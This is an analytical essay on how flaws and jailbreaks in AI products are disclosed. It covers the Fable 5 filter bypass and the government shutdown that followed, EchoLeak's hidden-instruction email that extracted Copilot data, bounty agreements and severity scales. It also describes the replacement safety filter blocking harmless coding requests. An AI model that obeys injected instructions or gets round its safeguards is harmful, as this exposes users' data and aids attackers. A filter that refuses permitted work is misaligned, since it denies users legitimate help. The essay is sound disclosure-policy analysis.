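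SpecterOps' *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026) argues that most of the risk in companies' AI systems comes from familiar security failures, which matter more because these systems have wider access and more autonomy. SpecterOps is itself a security firm, but Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticises AI red teams for concentrating on flaws in individual models and overlooking the wider systems around them. If they are right, a large library of attack prompts is a poor guide to what defenders should change, whether or not it helps attackers.

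### Do attackers already know?

Miessler's claim is plausible for skilled attackers. *How (not) to hack AI?* notes that attacks on language models are much easier for people to create than the older attacks on image-recognition systems. Attackers also use AI themselves. Lumelsky and Elbaz judged that a language model had probably written much of the code in the second Ray campaign, based on the code's structure and leftover explanatory comments.

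Attackers of middling skill matter more than the most skilled when judging the risk of publication. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that publication helps most in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", where attackers can apply a method but could not have found it. The best attackers can discover it without help, and the least capable can't use it even after reading about it.

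A ready-made prompt widens that zone because using it may take no more skill than copying and pasting, while an explanation of the technique leaves the reader some work to do. But Miessler predicted that AI tools would soon let anyone generate such attacks on request ("We are extremely close"). If he is right, fewer people will need a published prompt, and his argument will get stronger with time. Neither he nor Cox offered data on how many attackers use published prompts.

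Another common defence of publication is that similar prompts are already all over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe would reject this defence because if each researcher excuses their own release by pointing to other people's, everyone publishes without feeling responsible. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

### Why rules from software may not carry over

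Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about a different dispute, over OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would mass-produce fake text with it, and called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also borrowed from computer security, arguing that secrecy wouldn't work and that defenders needed access to the model.

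Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users can get it over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw anyway. Much misuse of AI does not meet these conditions. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

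That conclusion was about research that people can misuse, so it doesn't apply directly to flaws in AI products. The usual arguments about software still hold for conventional bugs such as Langflow's. Prompt injection falls between the two, because the vendor of a hosted assistant can at least give every user a partial fix at once.

Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss a closer comparison, a flaw in mechanical locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have been expensive and inconvenient. Locksmiths called him irresponsible; publishing flaws was normal in his field but not in theirs. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that letting users "decide for themselves" is less appealing when users have no good option. People who use AI assistants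 are usually better off than those building owners, because they can disconnect their email or refuse an agent permission to act, and reverse that choice later.

### Which details still help defenders

When a vendor disputes a flaw, users most need to know the conditions that make it dangerous. A company running Ray, for example, needed to know that the job interface had no login and that outsiders must not be able to reach it. OX advised users to keep such services off the public internet, run them in a sandbox, watch which tools their agents call, and disable or restrict products that have no fix. Users can follow that advice without having a working attack. The CVE record and scanning tools should include the same conditions, and the tools could show a disputed flaw along with the vendor's objection instead of leaving it out.

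Developers need more, because they have to recognise the mistake in their own code. OX's technical companion shows a short example of unsafe code next to the intended use. A capable attacker could work out an attack from it, but earlier reports had already revealed the pattern. A developer who corrects the mistake also protects everyone who installs the new version. The Flowise bypass is harder to judge. Other developers should know that a list of permitted programs isn't enough if one of those programs can start others, but OX also printed the exact command, which they didn't need in order to learn that.

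Signs of an attack help users find out if someone has already broken in, whether or not a fix exists. Oligo published a list of these signs for Ray, but such lists go out of date. GitLab removed the second campaign's account on 5 November 2025, and within days the attackers had moved to GitHub.

For prompt injection, the useful facts are where hidden instructions can enter, what the assistant can access, and how data can leave. A company can often close one of these routes in its own systems. The exact wording of a successful prompt helps the vendor test defences and researchers check the claim. But customers can do very little with it, and it is the part an unskilled attacker can use straight away. Cox's advice therefore seems right for exact prompts, and Miessler's for techniques. Miessler says careful testers already make this distinction.

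If a vendor denies that a flaw exists and the finder withholds the working attack, readers have only the finder's word against the vendor's. OX's demonstrations on live platforms made its findings much harder to dismiss. If both sides trusted an outside expert, that expert could achieve much the same by reproducing the attack in private and confirming publicly that it works, without publishing the attack itself.

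## Is it safer to report privately to the vendor or a government?

A private report keeps the details of a flaw from most attackers, at least for a while. Whether it also protects users depends on what the recipient does with it. Cursor left a flaw that Mindgard had reported unfixed for months. In June 2026, Amazon told US officials about a way around an AI model's safeguards, and a day later the model was offline worldwide.

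### Can the finder reach the vendor?

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) checked how 264 AI vendors receive reports. They drew their sample from the market-research company Gartner's product lists for nine categories of AI product. They looked for a reporting policy on each company's website, on the main bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt, a standard file in which websites can list a security contact. For 96 companies (36%), they found no reporting channel, not even an email address. They may have missed a few, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed those too.

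Forty percent of the sample ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 companies gave only a contact address. Companies that make AI models did best, with only 8% lacking a reporting channel, compared with 68% of the vendors of data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers find those platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. But attackers have broken into thousands of Ray servers, which is a reason to doubt that such platforms can do without a reporting channel.

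Just 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The study also sorted all 264 by their attitude to such reports. It called 46 of them proactive. These range from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, which explain in some detail what they want, to OpenAI, which sends problems with its models to a separate channel that pays nothing. Another 115 were silent, meaning that they take reports but don't mention AI. The remaining 103 were restrictive: seven refused AI reports, and the others were the 96 with no channel at all. (The counts don't quite fit together, since the proactive vendors and the seven refusers make 53 that mention AI, not 48.)

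"Restrictive" is a harsh word for a young company that never set up a security inbox. A company in the silent group may still act on reports, as Cursor did when it fixed prompt injections that outsiders had reported. However, Cursor's treatment of Mindgard shows that a published address doesn't guarantee an answer.

Vendors that mention AI in their policies mostly want reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security flaws. All nine policies that mention unauthorised access to data accept reports of it. Ten of the 14 that mention prompt injections accept them, but only three of the 11 that mention jailbreaks do. Google's explanation is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. The first reason is fair if the worst result is an offensive answer, but not if the answer helps the user attack someone else. These numbers are small and describe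 policies as of August 2025.

### Silence without an end date

A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI about a jailbreak he had found that made its model give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

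OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many harmful requests) that defeat their biology safeguards. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000. Its participants may say they take part, but they may not reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI (2026) raised its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July and kept the non-disclosure agreement. Under the terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the agreement had covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

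Unlike an embargo, these agreements have no end date. A finder who signs one can no longer threaten to publish, and so loses most of their power to hurry the vendor. Jailbreaks also tend to work on more than one company's model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to warn the other companies.

The vendor also decides how serious the finding is. Anthropic, for example, scores findings at its sole discretion, using an internal guide. A vendor that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to score low. It may even prefer not to answer, because a record of the report could help someone who later sues for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely mainly on the published terms and their own dealings with developers. They don't identify a serious jailbreak that a vendor left unfixed under such an agreement, though the agreement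 would make one hard to identify.

Anthropic is much less strict about other kinds of flaw. It supports publication of ordinary security flaws once it has agreed to the timing and confirmed in writing. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened an unpaid channel for reporting jailbreaks that make its Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks.

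| What the finder reports | May they publish after a fix? | May they warn other vendors? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security flaw, to Anthropic | Yes, after written confirmation | Yes, about similar flaws |
| Cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, to Anthropic | Yes, at a time coordinated with Anthropic | Yes |
| Biology jailbreak, to Anthropic's bounty | Only with Anthropic's consent | Unclear |
| Biology jailbreak, to OpenAI's bounty | Only with OpenAI's consent | Unclear |

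There are good reasons to be stricter about biology. When Langflow's flaw became public, its users could restrict access to their servers. But nobody can protect themselves from a biological weapon by reading about a jailbreak, so publication loses one of its main benefits. The possible harm is also far greater and can't be undone. Even after a fix, the jailbreak prompt may not be safe to publish, because a slightly altered version might get past the new safeguard, or the original might still work on another company's model.

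This justifies keeping the prompts and the model's harmful answers secret, perhaps permanently, but not hiding the fact that someone defeated the safeguards or how long the vendor took to respond. If the prompt may still work on other vendors' products, those vendors need to know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would similarly keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential, let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and explicitly allow them to tell governments and other affected developers.

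Strict terms can also increase public disclosure, because some researchers who refuse to sign them post their jailbreaks on social media instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite complaints about OpenAI's agreement on the forum Hacker News, including one from a user who works in the area and was reluctant to sign. Vendors should want to know how many capable testers stay away, but a few forum comments don't show this.

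### Four days of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations for defensive use. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 shared an underlying model with the new Mythos 5, and Anthropic had added filters, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. The filters also blocked many harmless requests, as a safety margin.

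Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable and got it to give some of the help that the filters were supposed to block. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what followed, relying partly on people familiar with Amazon. By their account, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day.

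The report to the government may have been less accidental than this makes it sound. A Politico source cited in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which doesn't say what they reported.

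The two sides give different accounts of Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

Early that evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls. They required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

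### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access rather than dismissing it as isolated. Officials didn't see rival models as the same kind of threat because they thought none was as capable as Mythos.

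That position makes some sense. If the filters were the only thing keeping the public from using Mythos's full abilities, a small gap in them could be an early sign of a larger one. Semafor also reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. As Nolan noted, nobody explained the evidence for this, and Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

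Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, Anthropic said that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor flaws that were already known. It said that other public models could find them too, without any bypass.

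Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported more specifically that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same flaws. It also disclosed, as the first statement had not, that Fable had once produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

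If these results are right, Amazon's finding added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. However, the vendor was testing its own product. The tests also covered only the tasks in Amazon's report, so they can't show whether someone could have used the same method to get more out of Fable.

Anthropic had also asked Katie Moussouris for her opinion. She runs the consultancy Luta Security, set up Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. She thought the researchers had got Fable to do routine defensive work, and that turning the results into test programs had taken several manual steps. She didn't consider this a bypass, and argued that Anthropic could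 not remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine. The size of the group is good evidence that defenders valued the model, but weak evidence about the bypass because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues had not read the report.

### What the new filter cost

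Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

So Moussouris was wrong that the behaviour couldn't be blocked, but right about the drawback. Anthropic said the new filter would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable passes a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Anthropic did not publish a figure for the extra false alarms to compare with the 99%.

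Developers quoted by it-daily had trouble with routine jobs, such as checking a program for unused lines. People who wrote low-level software in languages like C and Rust seemed to be affected most, and words such as "unsafe" in a project could trigger the filter. Fable's filters had been overcautious from the start, so the change made after Amazon's report can't explain all of these problems. But the change made the product worse for users who had never tried to get around the safeguards, and if Anthropic's comparison is right, it gave them very little protection.

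### Would public evidence have changed the outcome?

Amazon's report stayed private throughout the dispute. The main factual question was whether Fable had given any help that weaker models would not, which outsiders could have tested by giving those models the same tasks. Anthropic published its own comparison 18 days after the order. With access to the report, independent researchers could probably have produced one within a few days.

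Secrecy made sense before the shutdown because nobody could know whether the report was safe to publish until someone had answered that question. This reason was much weaker afterward, since attackers couldn't use the technique on a model that was offline. Moussouris described the technique in public while Fable was unavailable. Independent testers could also have examined the report in private and published only their comparison with other models.

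Better evidence might not have prevented the order, because officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to those receiving Mythos. An official with these concerns could want control of the model even after accepting that the bypass was minor.

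Published evidence would have made the order harder to justify by the jailbreak alone, and given customers more to judge than two conflicting accounts. The evidence might also have mattered in court. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

The case also shows a risk in reporting to a government. A vendor can fix the flaw, ignore it or dispute it, but a government can ban the product. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. People who find flaws may also become more cautious if they want a flaw fixed without millions of users losing the product. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, and the interests of the other companies that called, make their motives hard to judge.

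Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure requires. But the government acted only three days after Fable's release, and no agreement gave Anthropic a set time to investigate. A three-week embargo might have been enough, since Anthropic announced the new filter 18 days after the order.

### Grading jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with feedback from partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

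The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, it is rated CJS-0 and the other factors are not scored. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been rated serious, but the same result today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

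Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 by this method, based on Anthropic's own test results. Anthropic had argued for that conclusion before it wrote the scale, which is a reason for someone else to do the scoring. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still a sensible way to estimate attacker uplift, and the draft guards against leniency by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but never lower it. However, a vendor that wanted a low result could give a low score for capability gain at the start.

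The scale is less useful for deciding what to publish. It gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if a trusted finder has kept it secret. That is right for deciding how urgently to fix a flaw. But publishing a secret technique helps attackers more than repeating a well-known one, so a low discoverability score is a reason for more caution about publishing.

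*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed similar criteria but would have the government apply them. The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and decide what to make public. Such a process could have answered the main question about Fable before anyone issued an order. According to Anthropic, CAISI eventually tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

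These agencies wouldn't be neutral either. The NSA reportedly wanted controls on Anthropic before Amazon found anything, and CAISI belongs to the department that imposed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting finders appeal to an independent expert. A vendor could overrule the expert only if its leadership approved, and would have to count each such case in its published statistics. That seems a better check, provided the expert doesn't depend on the vendor for work.

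### Sending one report to everyone affected

Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers can tell other vendors what they found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the Fable affair. That seems likely, since Anthropic announced the channel in the same post as the model's return. But the channel covers only one kind of jailbreak in one model, and the finder still has to contact every other affected company.

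FLARE-AI, the free reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to save them that work. The finder answers a few questions about the flaw and fills in six required fields, or up to 30 for more detail. The tool then suggests recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases, and sends the same report to those the finder selects. It keeps no central copy by default. Finders can also stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 existing systems the team surveyed allowed.

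The tool can deliver a report but can't make a developer act on it. Security researchers tested early versions with flaws they had already found, and the team used their comments to improve the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Sending a dangerous jailbreak to many recipients makes a leak more likely, so finders should be selective about who receives it.

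Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to check finders' identities, grade the jailbreaks they report, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish their work and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish statistics on how long each developer takes to fix its models.

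The precedent for an AI clearinghouse is CERT/CC, which could put pressure on slow vendors by publishing flaws after 45 days. A clearinghouse couldn't responsibly publish a jailbreak that helps people make weapons. Its main means of pressure would be published statistics, which could embarrass a slow developer without showing anyone how to attack the developer's model. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and intelligence services would badly want to steal, and developers who funded it might expect lenient grades.

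The US government is setting up its own clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under an executive order of 2 June 2026, and Anthropic has promised to take part. After the Fable order, some finders and vendors may be more willing to trust an organisation that can't ban a product.

### Legal protection and legal duties

A finder may break a vendor's rules just by looking for a jailbreak, because most developers forbid attempts to get harmful answers. Many reporting policies therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and in 18% of the others. But a vendor that excludes jailbreaks from its policy may not extend the promise to people who report them.

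A promise from one vendor doesn't bind other companies or prosecutors. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent a private lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues call for stronger protection. Some limits would have to remain, because even possessing certain outputs, such as sexual images of children, can be a crime. FLARE-AI doesn't accept reports of such outputs and directs the finder to the proper authorities.

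Lawmakers can also place duties on the vendor. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. They have 24 hours to send a first warning to a national security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. They must send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. They must also tell affected users about the flaw and any precautions they can take.

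Security experts objected to the law when it was proposed because it would tell governments about unfixed flaws early, and officials could leak that information or use it for spying. Limiting the duty to flaws already under attack reduces the danger, since at least one attacker already knows about them. It also means a researcher's report alone doesn't trigger the duty. Amazon's finding would not have done so without evidence that someone had used it. Chatbots available only through a website may fall outside the Act, and it's unclear whether the Act's definition of a vulnerability covers jailbreaks.

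From 11 December 2027, the Act will also require vendors to publish a contact address for reports, adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Many of the 96 companies with no reporting channel would then have to create one if they sell software in the EU. Cursor's seven months without a fix would probably have raised a legal question under these rules, but Cursor could have argued that the behaviour Mindgard reported was not a vulnerability.

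## What do security firms gain by publishing, and how does that shape what they publish?

A security firm that reports a flaw privately usually means to publish it later, because publication helps it find customers. Protection is hard to sell on its merits, since a customer that suffers no break-in can't tell whether the product worked or nobody attacked. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021), in *A tale of two cybers*, argue that firms get around this by displaying their skill in public. Readers who see that a firm can analyze a difficult attack may conclude that it can also stop one. Their argument concerns reports on hacking campaigns, but the same reasoning applies to reports on flaws.

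### How a finding earns money

A security firm first picks a product that its potential customers use. Its researchers find a flaw, report it and, in most cases, wait for a fix. The firm then publishes an article on its website, often next to a button for booking a product demo, and tells journalists about it. News sites carry the story to people who don't read security firms' blogs.

Some of those readers become customers, and the firm's salespeople can mention the finding to others for years. Publishing also helps the firm hire, since many researchers want to publish under their own names. Investors and possible buyers of the firm read the same news. The intelligence scholar JD Work, quoted by Maschmeyer and colleagues, judged that most public threat reports were "marketing collateral" meant to attract customers, impress market analysts and interest investors.

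A bug bounty is usually worth much less to a security firm than the customers it can gain by publishing. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). If a firm charged each customer $50,000 a year, a modest figure invented for illustration, four new customers would bring in $200,000 a year. The firm can often collect the bounty as well, since many programmes allow publication after a fix. But bounties for biology jailbreaks come with non-disclosure agreements, so a firm that depends on publicity has little reason to work on those jailbreaks.

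Publicity favours a single dramatic flaw in a famous product, while bounties encourage finders to submit many reports. Cashdollar and Lefton (2026), in *AI in Vulnerability Discovery*, point out that finders can use AI to send in large numbers of unchecked reports and still profit if a few are valid. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bounty programme because of such reports.

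Investors are putting large sums into firms that use AI to attack their customers' systems to find weaknesses. RunSybil had raised $40 million by March (Goldman, 2026, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*), and Horizon3 had raised $250 million at a valuation of $2 billion by August (Dina, 2026, *Horizon3 hits $2bn for AI that hacks your own network*). These figures show how much a firm in this market can gain by standing out, but they don't show that publishing flaws brought in any of the money.

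### EchoLeak and the sale of Aim Security

Aim Security, an Israeli company, sold software for controlling how businesses use AI. According to SecurityWeek, it was used to secure employees' use of public AI tools, companies' private AI applications and agents, and the development of new agents. In January 2025 Aim's researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions extract internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. They told Microsoft that month and published on 11 June, after the flaw had been dealt with, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported that Microsoft assigned a CVE and said attackers had not accessed customers' data. Neither company appears to have announced a bounty.

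Aim gave the flaw a memorable name and coined the term "LLM Scope Violation" for the technique behind it. It also claimed that this was the first zero-click flaw in an AI product, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* repeated all three, opening with the words "In a world first" and using both the name and the term.

On 3 September, twelve weeks after the article, Cato Networks (2025) announced that it had bought Aim. Cato, which sells networking and security as a cloud service, had never acquired a company before. It didn't disclose the price, but Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security* cited an estimate of $375 million from the data company PitchBook.

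Cato mentioned EchoLeak when it announced its purchase of Aim, according to SecurityBrief, so it evidently thought the finding would impress its customers. That is evidence of how Cato presented the purchase, and weaker evidence of why it made it. Cato also said in the announcement that one of the world's largest financial services companies was using Aim's product. SentinelOne, F5, Check Point and CrowdStrike all agreed to buy AI-security companies in August and September 2025, so Aim might well have found a buyer without EchoLeak. The finding may have raised the price or brought Aim to Cato's attention, but only people involved in the negotiations would know.

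Akamai plans to buy LayerX, which sells security software for web browsers. In October 2025, LayerX published flaws in two AI browsers, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. This research may also have contributed to the purchase, but a notice on Akamai's website does not connect the deal to any published flaw. It gives the purpose as "to enforce AI usage control on any browser", which describes LayerX's product, not its research.

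### Hacktron's way into OpenAI

Hacktron was a much younger company when it published its best-known finding. It sells an AI system that tests each change to a customer's code for flaws. In May 2026 it raised $2.9 million from investors including the venture arm of Cambridge Enterprise, which described the founders as "elite competitive hackers".

On 25 July its researchers broke into OpenAI's public help forum through a flaw in the software that handled uploaded images. A mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them move from the forum to several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there to OpenAI's internal code. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini describe the break-in in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), which they published under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob.

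The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI's bounty programme that morning. They kept testing for several hours, used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to the internal code, added this to their report and stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse, which makes the forum software, had its own fix ready two days later.

OpenAI paid $6,500 on 1 September. It said the money was only for the flaw on its own side, and that its programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum. Hacktron published on 13 September, seven weeks after the fix.

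The hours of extra testing produced proof of access to OpenAI's own code, which made the report hard to dismiss. OpenAI might have taken longer to deal with a report about a help forum and a possible sign-in problem. The proof also let Hacktron call its story "Hacking OpenAI", when it would otherwise have been about a forum. Wanting the fix or wanting the headline might each have been enough to lead a researcher to do the same testing.

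Publishing brought Hacktron press coverage. Waqas (2026), in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*, emphasised that the researchers had used a model from OpenAI's main rival. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, described the popular version of the story as "built for clicks" and incomplete, but not false. Claude helped write one exploit, but people chose the target and found the sign-in mistake that led to the employees' accounts.

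Hacktron's page has a button for booking a demonstration. The article tells readers they are very likely affected if their applications accept certain image formats, and offers an email address for help. It also promotes a longer investigation of the same image software. Hacktron named that investigation HEIF Heist and gave it its own website.

On 6 November OpenAI announced that Hacktron would help test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron had broken through that kind of connection in July, so the link between the finding and the new work is much closer than in Aim's case, but it doesn't prove that one led to the other. OpenAI had announced a similar arrangement with another security firm, Cathedral, four days earlier, so it was bringing in outside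 testers anyway. OpenAI also already had Hacktron's full private report, so even if the finding won Hacktron the work, the firm might have won it without publishing.

### Targets, names, timing and detail

Publicity gives a firm reason to look for flaws in products people have heard of. Mindgard mentioned Cursor's seven million users and reported price of $60 billion near the start of its disclosure. The flaws disclosed in Copilot include EchoLeak, CoSnitch, SearchLeak and ReLeak. This preference often serves the public too, since a flaw in Copilot can affect far more people than one in an obscure product. But a firm has less to gain from studying a product with many users but few who would buy protection, such as a homework helper or a chatbot for a charity's clients, even though the public would still benefit.

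Security firms name flaws partly as marketing. An early success was Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, for which the Finnish firm Codenomicon made a logo and a website. Neel Mehta of Google had found the same flaw independently, but people remember it by the name Codenomicon gave it. A good name also helps users, who are more likely to discuss and search for "EchoLeak" than CVE-2025-32711. But a firm can name any flaw, however minor. In response, CERT/CC set up an automatic account in 2020 that gave every new CVE a harmless random name, so that having a name would no longer suggest danger.

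Conferences can affect when a firm publishes. Black Hat and DEF CON, the best-known hacking conferences, take place in Las Vegas each August, and Black Hat selects its talks months ahead. In August 2025 the firm Zenity used Black Hat to present attacks on ChatGPT, Cursor and several other AI products under the name AgentFlayer. A firm with an August talk may stay quiet until then about a flaw that the vendor fixed in May, or press a vendor to finish a fix before the talk. Staying quiet mainly harms users of self-hosted products, who may put off the update. How often this happens is unknown, and neither EchoLeak nor the Hacktron article came out at a conference.

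Competition gives security firms a reason to publish quickly. A firm that waits may lose the credit to someone else who finds the same flaw, and this risk grows as more people search with the same AI tools. A firm that depends on publicity gains almost nothing from publishing second, even though users are equally well protected whoever gets the credit.

The motive can also affect how much detail a firm publishes. Users may need only a simple warning and a workaround, but a full account of each obstacle and how the researchers got past it shows more skill and earns other researchers' admiration. This pushes firms toward publishing more about the attack than customers can use. But many firms also sell fuller private reports to subscribers, which gives them a reason to hold some details back. *A tale of two cybers* describes the free report as partly an advertisement for the paid one. People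 who can't pay get only what the firm chose to give away, as Cybersecurity Dive noted, and because companies depend on one another's systems, the risk spreads to others too.

### Which threats do commercial reports leave out?

The best measurements of this selection concern attacks rather than flaws in products. Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. They wanted to know how often the firms covered attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities. Governments often target these groups, but the groups can seldom afford expensive protection.

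Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed such an attack. It was the main subject in 22 of them, a secondary matter in 30 and a passing mention in 30. Just eight covered the use of commercial spyware, the ready-made hacking tools that companies sell to governments, although independent researchers had traced this spyware to 51 countries by 2018.

The firms also reported mainly on regions where they had customers. Apart from three reports on Egypt, they recorded no attacks on civil society in Africa or South America. The much smaller set of independent reports recorded twelve in Africa and six in South and Central America.

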